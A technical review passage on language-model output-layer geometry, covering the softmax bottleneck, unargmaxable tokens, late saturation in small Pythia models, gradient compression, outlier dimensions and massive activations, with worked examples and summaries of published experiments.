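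*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) tested the rounding explanation by changing only the precision of the output layer. It trained untied models with 28 million parameters at a high learning rate. Runs that used bfloat16 for both the output layer's calculations and its stored weights failed first, and runs that used it only for the calculations failed later. All five runs with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable, even though their scores grew too. In bfloat16, μ-centering, z-loss and gradient descent with momentum on the output layer each prevented the failure and kept the rounding error small.

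Something besides the common shift also causes this instability. Chen and colleagues trained 404-million-parameter models with μ-centering and an AdamW output layer that they had tuned for long training. These models still diverged at the highest learning rate, while models that used gradient descent on the output layer remained stable at that rate.

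## Is the softmax bottleneck a cause?

The softmax bottleneck is the limit that a model's hidden size sets on the table of scores it can produce. Mathematically, a model can have this bottleneck without anisotropy, or anisotropy without the bottleneck. The two appeared together late in the training of some small Pythia models, which suggested that a model too narrow for its task ends up with degenerate vectors. But a later model of the same width showed no such degeneration, so the bottleneck alone does not cause it. The narrow output layer may still slow training, because it passes back only a small part of the error signal.

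### Too few dimensions for the table

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, treated a language model as a large table with one row per context and one column per token. Each entry is a score, h · e(i). If the rows of H are the hidden states for all contexts and the rows of W are the output embeddings, the whole table is:

scores = H Wᵀ

Both matrices have d columns, where d is the hidden size, so the rank of the table is at most d. The rank is the number of rows needed to rebuild all the others as weighted sums. With a hidden size of 768, the scores in every context are weighted sums of the same 768 patterns over the vocabulary, however powerful the layers below are.

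Let A be the matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row per context. Adding a constant to a whole row of logits doesn't change the softmax output, so the model's logits only have to match A up to one constant per row. This lowers the required rank by at most 1. If the embedding dimension d is less than rank(A) − 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context.

Suppose a language has only three tokens, "is", "was" and "road", and three contexts. Each context gives a different token a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, so the favoured token's log-probability is higher by log 8, or 2.08. After subtracting a suitable constant from each row, the table is:

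| Context | is | was | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Second | −0.69 | 1.39 | −0.69 |
| Third | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.39 |

The three rows add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third. The rank is therefore 2, and two dimensions are enough to produce this table. The output embeddings can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. Each hidden state can have length 1.39 and point in the same direction as its favoured token's embedding.

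With only one dimension, each output embedding is a single number, so the score of the token with the middle number always lies between the other two scores. The model therefore cannot give that token a probability of 0.8, even if its layers represent the context perfectly.

Nobody knows the rank of A for a real language, because nobody has the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it is high, arguing that next-token probabilities depend on context in too many ways for a few hundred patterns to cover. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history.

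"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" also introduced a model without this limit, a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several softmax distributions from different hidden vectors and averages their probabilities. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the scores, so the resulting table of log probabilities can have any rank. On the Penn Treebank, the mixture lowered the test perplexity of a recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This improvement is consistent with the paper's hypothesis, but it does not measure the rank of English.

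The rank argument also does not show how large the errors are. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. This suggests that most of the unavoidable error falls on unlikely tokens.

Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely one, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, suppose all the output embeddings lie on a circle. A hidden state that points in the direction of one token's embedding makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability from 1/N towards 1, where N is the number of tokens. But with 50,000 tokens evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the hidden state needs a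 length of about 670 million to give that token a probability of 0.99, so no model would learn this solution.

### Why the limit does not imply a cone

The three-token example shows that the bottleneck and anisotropy can each occur without the other. In one dimension, the model fails even though its output embeddings of −1, 0 and 1 have a mean of zero. The model succeeds in two dimensions, and it would still succeed if adding the same vector to every output embedding moved them into a narrow cone.

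Stretching the embeddings doesn't change the rank limit either. Stretching every output embedding along one direction and shrinking the hidden states along it by the same factor leaves all the scores unchanged. For the same reason, effective rank can fall while rank stays the same. A matrix with one very large singular value and 511 small, nonzero ones has a low effective rank, but in exact arithmetic it can still produce score tables of rank 512.

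Yang and colleagues did not claim that the bottleneck produces a cone. Linking the two requires a further assumption that a model with too few dimensions learns to concentrate its output embeddings in a few of them. This is not obvious, because such a model would benefit from using all its dimensions equally, which would make its output matrix more isotropic.

### Tokens that can never come first

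The arrangement of the output embeddings can rule out some predictions even when a model has many dimensions. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "woman" and "man", whose embeddings tend to form a parallelogram. If king − man equals queen − woman exactly, the scores of "king" and "woman" add up to the same total as those of "queen" and "man". The probabilities then satisfy:

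p(king) p(woman) = p(queen) p(man)

No hidden state can therefore give "king" and "woman" probabilities of 0.45 each and the other two words 0.05 each, because the products would be unequal (0.2025 and 0.0025).

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) describes a stricter case, in which a token can never be the model's top prediction because its output embedding lies inside the convex hull of the others. A point inside the hull is a weighted average of other embeddings, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed the highest of them.

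In the two-dimensional example, suppose a fourth token, "dog", has its output embedding at (0, 0), inside the triangle formed by the other three. Its score is always 0. The other three scores always add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or more. "Dog" therefore never scores higher than all three, and its probability never exceeds 1/4. A model that always picks the top token could not produce "dog", although one that samples from its probabilities still could.

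Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in recurrent models with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, trained on WikiText-2. Among words classed as interior in a standard 100-dimensional model, the 500 with the highest peak probabilities in the training text had an average peak of 0.018%, compared with 89% for words outside the interior set. A model based on counts of three-word sequences gave the interior words an average peak of 16%, so rarity alone does not explain their low probabilities in the recurrent model.

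The number of interior words, which ranged from about 2,000 to 6,000, is much less informative. Exact tests were too slow, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate one and set its threshold to classify at least 1,000 words as interior in each model. They checked it against an exact method only in ten or fewer dimensions. Interior words also had little effect on overall performance. In one of their models, adding the count-based model in contexts where an interior word was likely lowered test perplexity only from 67.4 to 67.0, although it halved perplexity on the interior words.

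*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) presents an exact test of whether a token can score highest, and the test works on full-sized models. For each token, the search starts with a hidden state equal to the token's own output embedding. If another token scores higher, the search reflects the hidden state across the plane on which the two tokens tie, and tries again. After 2,500 failures, the test uses linear programming to determine whether any hidden state with coordinates between −100 and 100 puts the token first.

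A test of seven language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, found no unpredictable tokens, meaning tokens that can never receive the highest probability. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 models came from one collection of 32 with a hidden size of 512. The affected tokens were rare and mostly single characters. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and the Russian for "preliminary". *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same test found no unpredictable tokens in two more language models.

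A small hidden size makes these tokens more likely, but it was not decisive in the models that Grivas and colleagues tested. In one collection, they found small translation models with 256 or 512 dimensions easier to verify than their larger teacher models with 1,024. They expected a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens with random output embeddings to contain no unpredictable tokens above about 30 dimensions.

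Anisotropy does not create unpredictable tokens, either. Shifting or stretching all the embeddings together moves their convex hull with them, so the same tokens remain inside it. Both problems mainly affect rare tokens, which may simply be because training rarely pulls their embeddings toward hidden states.

### Late saturation in Pythia

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) proposed a link between the softmax bottleneck and anisotropy. They studied the Pythia models, which have many checkpoints saved over about 300 billion tokens of training. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on the training distribution rose late in training, a pattern known as saturation. The final losses of these small models were on average 8% higher than predicted by a formula fitted to the larger models.

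Performance also declined on benchmarks. Between the 160-million-parameter model's best checkpoint and its final one, perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, rose from 24.6 to 32.9. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% to 73.4%.

The output matrices of the small models changed at around the same time, in two stages. First their singular values became steadily more equal, until they were almost uniform. Then the largest singular value abruptly rose far above the rest. In models with 160 million parameters or fewer, the average cosine similarity between the final layer's hidden states also rose sharply around the point of saturation. Larger models had more stable singular values and a nearly isotropic final layer.

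The first stage is expected in a model that needs every dimension it has. The bottleneck explains the second stage less easily, because concentrating on one direction does not relieve a shortage of dimensions. Godey and colleagues suspected that the new dominant directions reflect token frequency, but left this for later research. The 410-million-parameter model also fits the bottleneck explanation poorly, because its loss rose without the same changes in its output matrix and final layer.

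Godey and colleagues tested how many dimensions a model needs by freezing several trained models, including Llama-7B, and training new output layers of limited rank on their hidden states. Each new output layer was a product of two matrices, W = AB, whose inner dimension r set the maximum rank. Perplexity worsened noticeably once r fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They therefore concluded that the softmax bottleneck is a problem for models with hidden sizes below 1,000.

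This threshold is approximate. The experiment may overstate the damage because the frozen layers could not adapt to the narrower output. It may also have missed smaller benefits from widths above 1,000, which Godey and Artzi later found when they trained all the layers together.

They also estimated the dimensionality of language itself from counts of five-token sequences. They tabulated the distribution of the next token for each four-token context, then measured how well a table of lower rank could approximate the full one. The error halved with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions but became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000.

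These numbers are far larger than any normal hidden size, but they do not show that a model needs 10,000 dimensions, because they describe a table of probabilities and the rank argument concerns a table of log-probabilities. The ranks of the two tables can differ enormously. In the example with tokens on a circle, scores of rank 2 can make every token nearly certain in its own context, and the resulting table of probabilities has full rank. Godey and colleagues also derived a bound on the extra loss from a low-rank output layer, but described it as loose. In their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, performance held up even with a poor approximation of the full output matrix.

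Pythia was the only family of small models with enough public checkpoints for this analysis. Single checkpoints of other models gave mixed results. The smallest GPT-2 had strong anisotropy in its final layer, but OPT-125m, a Meta model of about the same size, did not. Godey and colleagues concluded that small models are at risk of saturation, not that all of them saturate.

### The same width without a collapse

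Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training a new 14-million-parameter model in the style of OLMo, with the same configuration as Pythia-14M except for one change to the architecture. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward blocks of a layer run in parallel, so both take the same hidden state as input. In the new model they run in sequence, so the feed-forward block takes the hidden state after attention has added to it.

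Pythia-14M showed a sharp drop in the effective rank of its output matrix and a rise in loss near the end of training. The new model showed neither, although both models have the same hidden size and so their logit matrices have the same maximum rank. The bottleneck is therefore not enough on its own to cause the collapse. It could still be one of several conditions for the collapse, since this experiment did not include a wide model that collapsed.

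Kulkarni and colleagues suspected parallel attention, which other researchers had found to perform worse in some models. They also noted that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M's output matrix was much higher than in their own models. Neither observation settles the cause, because the comparison involves only one model on each side and separate training runs can differ in ways other than architecture. A stronger test would train models with each form of attention, using the same code and several random seeds.

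Another of their 14-million-parameter models had a much lower effective rank than the replication, but its loss did not rise. It used batches of 32 and trained on only 8 billion tokens, so it is weaker evidence about very long training runs. Its effective rank fell gradually, whereas Pythia-14M's dropped abruptly. An abrupt drop may be a sign of training instability that also damages the model's predictions.

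They concluded that a low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation. The second model supports the claim that it is not sufficient. But neither of their two models saturates with a high effective rank, which is what it would take to show that a low one is not necessary. The best candidate is the 410-million-parameter Pythia model in the earlier study. In their wider set of models, batch size and weight decay changed the effective rank even when the hidden size stayed the same, which is another reason to doubt that the bottleneck is the main cause.

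### A bottleneck for gradients

The narrow output layer also affects how a model learns. At each position, the gradient of the loss on the scores is a vector g with one entry per token, the difference p(i) − y(i) between its predicted and target probability. The layers below receive only the gradient on the hidden state, which has d entries:

gradient on h = Wᵀ g

This step removes any part of g that is perpendicular to all the columns of W. Godey and Artzi measured the removed part in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. Its length was about 95% to 99% that of g, and the remaining part had a cosine of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 with g.

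Those two results are equivalent, because the missing and remaining parts of the gradient are at right angles. If the cosine is 0.2, the missing part has √(1 − 0.2²), or 98%, of the full length. A random output matrix would give similar numbers, since projecting a vector onto 2,048 random directions in a 50,000-dimensional space keeps about √(2,048/50,000), or 0.20, of its length. Training therefore does not seem to align the output matrix with the most useful parts of the gradient.

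It is less clear whether the model loses anything it could have used. Wᵀg is the exact gradient for the hidden state, and the part of g that it leaves out describes changes in the scores that no change in the hidden state could produce. The update to the output embeddings uses all of g. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the compression slows learning.

Godey and Artzi trained eight models, each with six transformer layers, a width of 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters. They limited the rank of the output layer to values from 32 to 4,096. After 11 billion tokens, a higher rank always gave a lower loss. The model with rank 4,096 needed only 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the model with rank 32, so it learned about 16 times as fast. Even between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, the average score on standard tests differed by 0.55 points. But a low-rank output layer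 limits both what the model can express and the gradients it passes back, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

To separate them, Godey and Artzi invented a language called SpamLang, in which each text repeats a single randomly chosen token. A transformer with only two dimensions can represent the solution in principle, so the limit on expressiveness should not matter. They trained a transformer with a hidden size of 576 on 41 million tokens of this language. It learned the task with small vocabularies, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it did not learn properly at any learning rate they tried.

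This result fits the gradient explanation, but part of the failure may have a simpler cause, which is that the model had too few examples of each token. The amount of text was fixed, so a token appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary of 1,024 and only about 300 times with the largest. Those appearances also came in long runs, so each token appeared in far fewer separate texts.

A mixture of softmaxes would not remove the gradient bottleneck. It can raise the rank of the score table, but its gradient still has to pass through a hidden state with d entries. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) tried a different remedy, a second output layer that copies tokens from earlier in the text. This layer compares the current hidden state with earlier ones and turns the matches into probabilities for the tokens at those positions. The model then mixes the two predictions:

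p = (1 − λ) p(ordinary) + λ p(copy)

The weight λ depends on the context, and the model learns it from the usual training loss. At 1.7 billion parameters with full attention, the model with the addition reached the ordinary model's final loss with about a fifth fewer training tokens. Predictions also improved for tokens that the model did not copy, which supports the idea that the second route improves learning in general. But about 60% of the tokens in the training data had appeared earlier in the text, so a direct way to copy them is useful in itself.

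The gradient bottleneck exists whether or not the output embeddings are anisotropic, and a common shift does not affect the gradient that the hidden state receives. Stretching does matter here, unlike in the rank argument, because a gradient step on the hidden state changes the scores in proportion to WWᵀg. This multiplies the part of g along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so when the matrix is stretched, the step corrects some errors much faster than others. If this were the main problem, making the singular values more equal should help, but training became slower when Godey and Artzi penalized output matrices that were far from orthogonal.

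They also tracked the missing share of the gradient during the training of OLMo 2 1B and found that it stayed almost constant. That model is wider than the Pythia models that collapsed, so the comparison is indirect. Still, a constraint that is present from the start and hardly changes does not explain why an output matrix would collapse suddenly near the end of training.

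## Do a few outlier dimensions account for anisotropy?

In the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three of the 768 coordinates contribute most of the average cosine between hidden states. Deleting these outlier dimensions makes unrelated tokens look much less similar. This mainly shows which coordinates contain the common component. It doesn't explain why hidden states have one, or why the token embedding matrix is shifted, since that shift can be large without any outlier dimension.

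### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to find which coordinates make unrelated tokens similar. Coordinate k contributes the following to the cosine of u and v:

c(k) = u(k) v(k) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For example, (10, 1, 2) and (10, −2, 1) have a cosine of 100/105, or 0.95. The first coordinate contributes 0.95, and the other two contribute −0.02 and 0.02. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are at right angles.

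Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. They did this for every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a 2019 transformer that learns to predict tokens in varying orders. The table gives the two most anisotropic layers of each model, with two sets of static word vectors for comparison. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.13%.

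| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT | 10 | 0.40 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 7 | 0.71 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 10 | 0.89 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
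| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| word2vec | – | 0.13 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | – | 0.10 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of that mean is about 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 coordinates sum to about 460.

When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors from each layer, the average cosine never exceeded 0.25. They concluded that anisotropy is an artifact of a few coordinates rather than a property of the whole space. This is slightly too strong, because 0.25 is still well above zero. A coordinate's share of the average cosine can also understate its effect, since one huge value lengthens the vector and so reduces every other coordinate's contribution. In layer 11 of XLNet, the other 767 coordinates contribute only 0.4%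 of the average cosine, but if the huge coordinate is nearly constant, deleting it leaves an average cosine of about 0.17.

The average cosine is nearly equal to the squared length of the mean unit vector ū, so the average contribution of coordinate k is nearly equal to the square of ū's kth coordinate. The table therefore shows how the common component is divided among the coordinates, whatever produced it.

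### Constant and variable coordinates

A large coordinate with the same value for every token raises all cosines but hardly changes which pairs are most similar. If its value varies between tokens, it can also change how the pairs rank. To separate the two effects, Timkey and van Schijndel recalculated the cosines without the coordinates that contributed most to them, then measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

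Without its largest contributor, layer 11 of BERT kept only 5% of the variation, and the final layer of XLNet kept 3%. In those layers, the cosine of two hidden states is mostly a comparison of single numbers. GPT-2's final layer kept 82% without one coordinate and 23% without three, while word2vec kept over 99%. (The published values for removing three and five coordinates are identical in all 52 transformer layers, so one set is probably a mistake.)

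The large coordinates also distorted an earlier result about context. Ethayarajh found that in the last layers of GPT-2, two uses of the same word were hardly more similar than two random words. Timkey and van Schijndel reproduced this, but after removing five coordinates, they found that two uses of the same word were clearly more similar than random words in every layer of every model. The late layers therefore preserve more of a word's identity than the raw cosines show.

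### Standardization

Deleting coordinates requires a decision about how many to delete. Standardization avoids this by putting all coordinates on the same scale:

z(k) = (x(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k)

Here μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate k over a large sample of tokens. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of a large coordinate, and dividing by the standard deviation stops the variable part from dominating.

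Standardization brings the average cosine close to zero almost automatically, because it removes the mean. Agreement with human judgments is a better test of whether it helps. Timkey and van Schijndel ran this test on four collections of human similarity ratings, with 4,577 word pairs in total. They represented each word by the average of its hidden states in 200 to 500 sentences. Standardization raised the correlation with the ratings in nearly every layer of all four models, except the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had seemed to lose much of the words' meaning, now agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better.

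Other corrections were less reliable. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also vary strongly. Removing seven directions with all-but-the-top did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing the coordinates with their ranks helped everywhere, though often less than standardization.

Standardization does not make hidden states isotropic in every sense, because it does not remove correlations between coordinates. Suppose all 768 coordinates have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 77.7 along one diagonal direction and 0.9 along every direction perpendicular to it, and the IsoScore is only 0.11.

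### Position, normalization and the optimizer

There are several explanations of how the large values arise. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) attribute them to position. In the version of BERT they studied, 96.6% of hidden states had their smallest value in the same coordinate. That coordinate also stood out in BERT's position vector for the first token of a text. In RoBERTa, one coordinate had the largest value in every hidden state and in nearly all position vectors from the fourth onwards.

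Luo and colleagues then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and the outliers appeared only in the model with position vectors. But without them, RoBERTa cannot tell what order the words are in, and its perplexity was 354 instead of 4.3. The outliers may be missing because that model learned so little.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found a more direct source in the weights of layer normalization, which BERT applies at the end of every layer. These weights are a learned scale g(k) and offset b(k) for each coordinate k. In the common uncased version of BERT, both g and b were more than three standard deviations from their averages in coordinates 308 and 381, in at least half the layers. The offset adds the same vector to every token, so a large b(k) creates a common component. A large g(k) mainly spreads the token vectors out along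 coordinate k.

Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the outlier coordinates in a trained BERT's token vectors, position vectors, and the normalization that follows them. The outliers still appeared in the layers above. Position vectors might cause outliers to start forming during training, but a trained BERT does not need them to produce outliers.

Layer normalization cannot be the general explanation either, because GPT-2's layers do not end with it. Kovaleva and colleagues traced that model's sensitive coordinates to the output weights of the feed-forward block instead. The normalization weights also do not explain why training makes particular coordinates special.

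Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked this last question in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In theory, rotating the running total h and adjusting the weight matrices to match leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so no coordinate should matter more than any other direction. Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalization and limited numerical precision as the source of the special coordinates, and tentatively attributed them to the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's updates separately.

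*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a later study, firmly attributes the effect to Adam. It explains this with a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains the network, and reverses the rotation. Gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam does not, because its path depends on the choice of axes. For example, suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves parallel to (3, 4). Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, so it moves parallel to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along the first new axis, which is parallel to (3, 4) in the old coordinates.

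This can explain why large values gather in single coordinates, but not why tokens share a large value. A common component of the same length spread over all 768 coordinates would raise the average cosine just as much.

### Token frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. They found that an input token's frequency in the training data correlated much more strongly with the size of its hidden state in outlier coordinates than in random ones. In BERT, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the first layers for coordinate 308.

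Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in protein and audio models, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. This fits the frequency explanation, though these models differ from BERT in many other ways. An image model did have outliers, and disabling two of them cut its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Images contain no common and rare words, so a skewed vocabulary cannot be the only cause. The experiments also did not change token frequencies, so the claim in the paper's title that frequency drives the outliers is stronger than the evidence.

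Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the frequency of the tokens a model predicts, not the tokens it reads. They examined the last layer of eight larger models and defined an outlier dimension as one whose median value, over 50,000 Wikipedia passages, is among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among its 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. The table shows the effect of setting these outlier dimensions to zero.

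| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, without them | Distinct tokens predicted, full | Distinct tokens predicted, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
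| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect in any model. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the".

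Macocco and colleagues explain this by how the outlier dimensions affect token scores. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions together add about 5 to the score of a token such as "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 against a token that gets no such addition. Even in contexts where the model correctly predicts "States", these dimensions push the prediction towards "the", but the other 5,084 dimensions outweigh them.

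This suggests a possible use for the common component of the last layer. If all hidden states share a component m, it adds m · e(i) to the score of token i in every context, acting as a bias for each token. A model can use this bias to represent token frequency and the rest of the hidden state to represent the context. However, this explanation fits only five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel out, and in StableLM, removing the outlier dimensions made predictions less varied.

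Puccetti and colleagues had observed the opposite in BERT, which predicted frequent tokens more often after its outliers were removed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that BERT has an explicit bias for each token. If removing the outliers destroys information about the context, the remaining bias would still favour common tokens.

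### What breaks without the outlier dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues measured how much BERT-type models depend on the outlier coordinates. They set the normalization scale and offset to zero at those coordinates in every layer, which changed at most 144 weights in models with over 100 million. The table gives the loss on masked words in Wikipedia text.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after zeroing as many random weights |
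|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

The damage in GPT-2 was smaller. Disabling one coordinate in the 770-million-parameter version raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

BERT also lost up to 44 points on standard language tasks when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outlier dimensions after fine-tuning. When they disabled them before fine-tuning, BERT lost at most 2.9 points on any task, so it can learn to do these tasks without those dimensions.

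These results seem to contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that the coordinates with the most influence on cosine had little influence on predictions, especially in GPT-2 and XLNet. But they disabled one coordinate in one layer at a time, and only in the last four layers, while Kovaleva and colleagues disabled outliers throughout the model. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled outliers only in the last two layers of BERT, the loss rose from 2.30 to just 2.67.

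Luo and colleagues deleted the coordinates only from the finished hidden states, so the model itself ran normally. A simple classifier trained on these shortened vectors was about as accurate on three sentiment tests as one trained on the full vectors. Cosine similarity also detected slightly more accurately whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, improving from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. The large coordinates therefore matter to the layers trained with them, but contain little information needed for tasks that use the finished vectors.

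Setting a coordinate to zero may also make the model fail even if the coordinate carried no information about the text. If its value is usually near 180, later layers never received zero there during training. Replacing the coordinate with its usual value would show whether the failure comes from lost information or from the unfamiliar input, but the experiments on outlier dimensions described here used only zero. Experiments on massive activations have made this comparison.

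### Massive activations

A massive activation is an extremely large value that occurs at only a few particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in the hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, they found at most four at a time, in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the first token and of the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These activations appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

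Setting these four values to zero at layer 2 cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37% and raised its perplexity to infinity. Setting them to their average values instead had no noticeable effect on either measure. The model depends on these values being large, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

Sun and colleagues explain this need through attention. Each attention block first normalizes the hidden states. At a token with massive activations, a few values are so much larger than the rest that the normalized vector is almost the same in every text. Other tokens direct most of their attention to this token and receive a nearly constant vector from it, so the attention block in effect adds a fixed bias. When Sun and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 an explicit learned bias of this kind, massive activations did not develop.

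The values become this large within a single layer, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that one fixed coordinate in the input to a particular feed-forward block controls them. Many current models use blocks that multiply two weighted sums of the same input. If one input coordinate t is much larger than the others, both sums are roughly proportional to t, so their product grows with t². The output is then t² times a fixed mixture of a few columns of the block's last weight matrix, and these columns have their largest entries in the massive coordinates. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the values became too large for float16, a number format with a maximum near 65,500.

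Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions in which tokens they affect. Sun and colleagues applied an existing definition of outlier features to Llama 2 and found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of them in a coordinate with massive activations. One image model had a coordinate with large values at all positions but no massive activations.

Unlike massive activations, outlier dimensions can substantially raise the average cosine between ordinary tokens. If two of 4,096 tokens have massive activations, they appear in about 0.1% of all pairs, so they can change the average cosine by at most about 0.002. In GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found that first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99 with each other in layers 2 to 11. The average among the other tokens was still 0.62, which massive activations at the first token cannot explain.

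Massive activations can still distort measurements that depend on vector length. In layer 8 of GPT-2, removing the three coordinates with the highest variance left less than 1% of the variation in distances between hidden states. Removing the three coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity left 80% of the variation in cosine similarity. A few tokens with very long vectors probably dominate the distances, while cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

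Outlier dimensions can also make centering increase anisotropy. Suppose someone samples hidden states from Llama 2 7B in texts of 128 tokens. The first token of each text has values of about 2,560 and −1,510 in two coordinates, so the mean is about 20 and −12 there, even if all other tokens have values near zero. Subtracting this mean moves those other tokens to about −20 and 12. By a rough estimate from the published sizes, that shift alone would raise their average cosine from 0 to about 0.5. Standardization avoids most of the problem because it also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. For the first of the two coordinates, that is about 225, which reduces the −20 to −0.09.

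### A cause or a location?

Outlier dimensions cause a high average cosine only in the arithmetic sense that removing them lowers it. Subtracting the mean also lowers it, but that doesn't make the mean the cause of the common component. The closest thing to a causal mechanism is BERT's normalization offset, which adds the same vector to every token in each layer. For other models, the evidence supports two partial explanations. Adam probably concentrates the common component in a few coordinates, and training may preserve a fixed contribution to the scores or to attention because it is useful.

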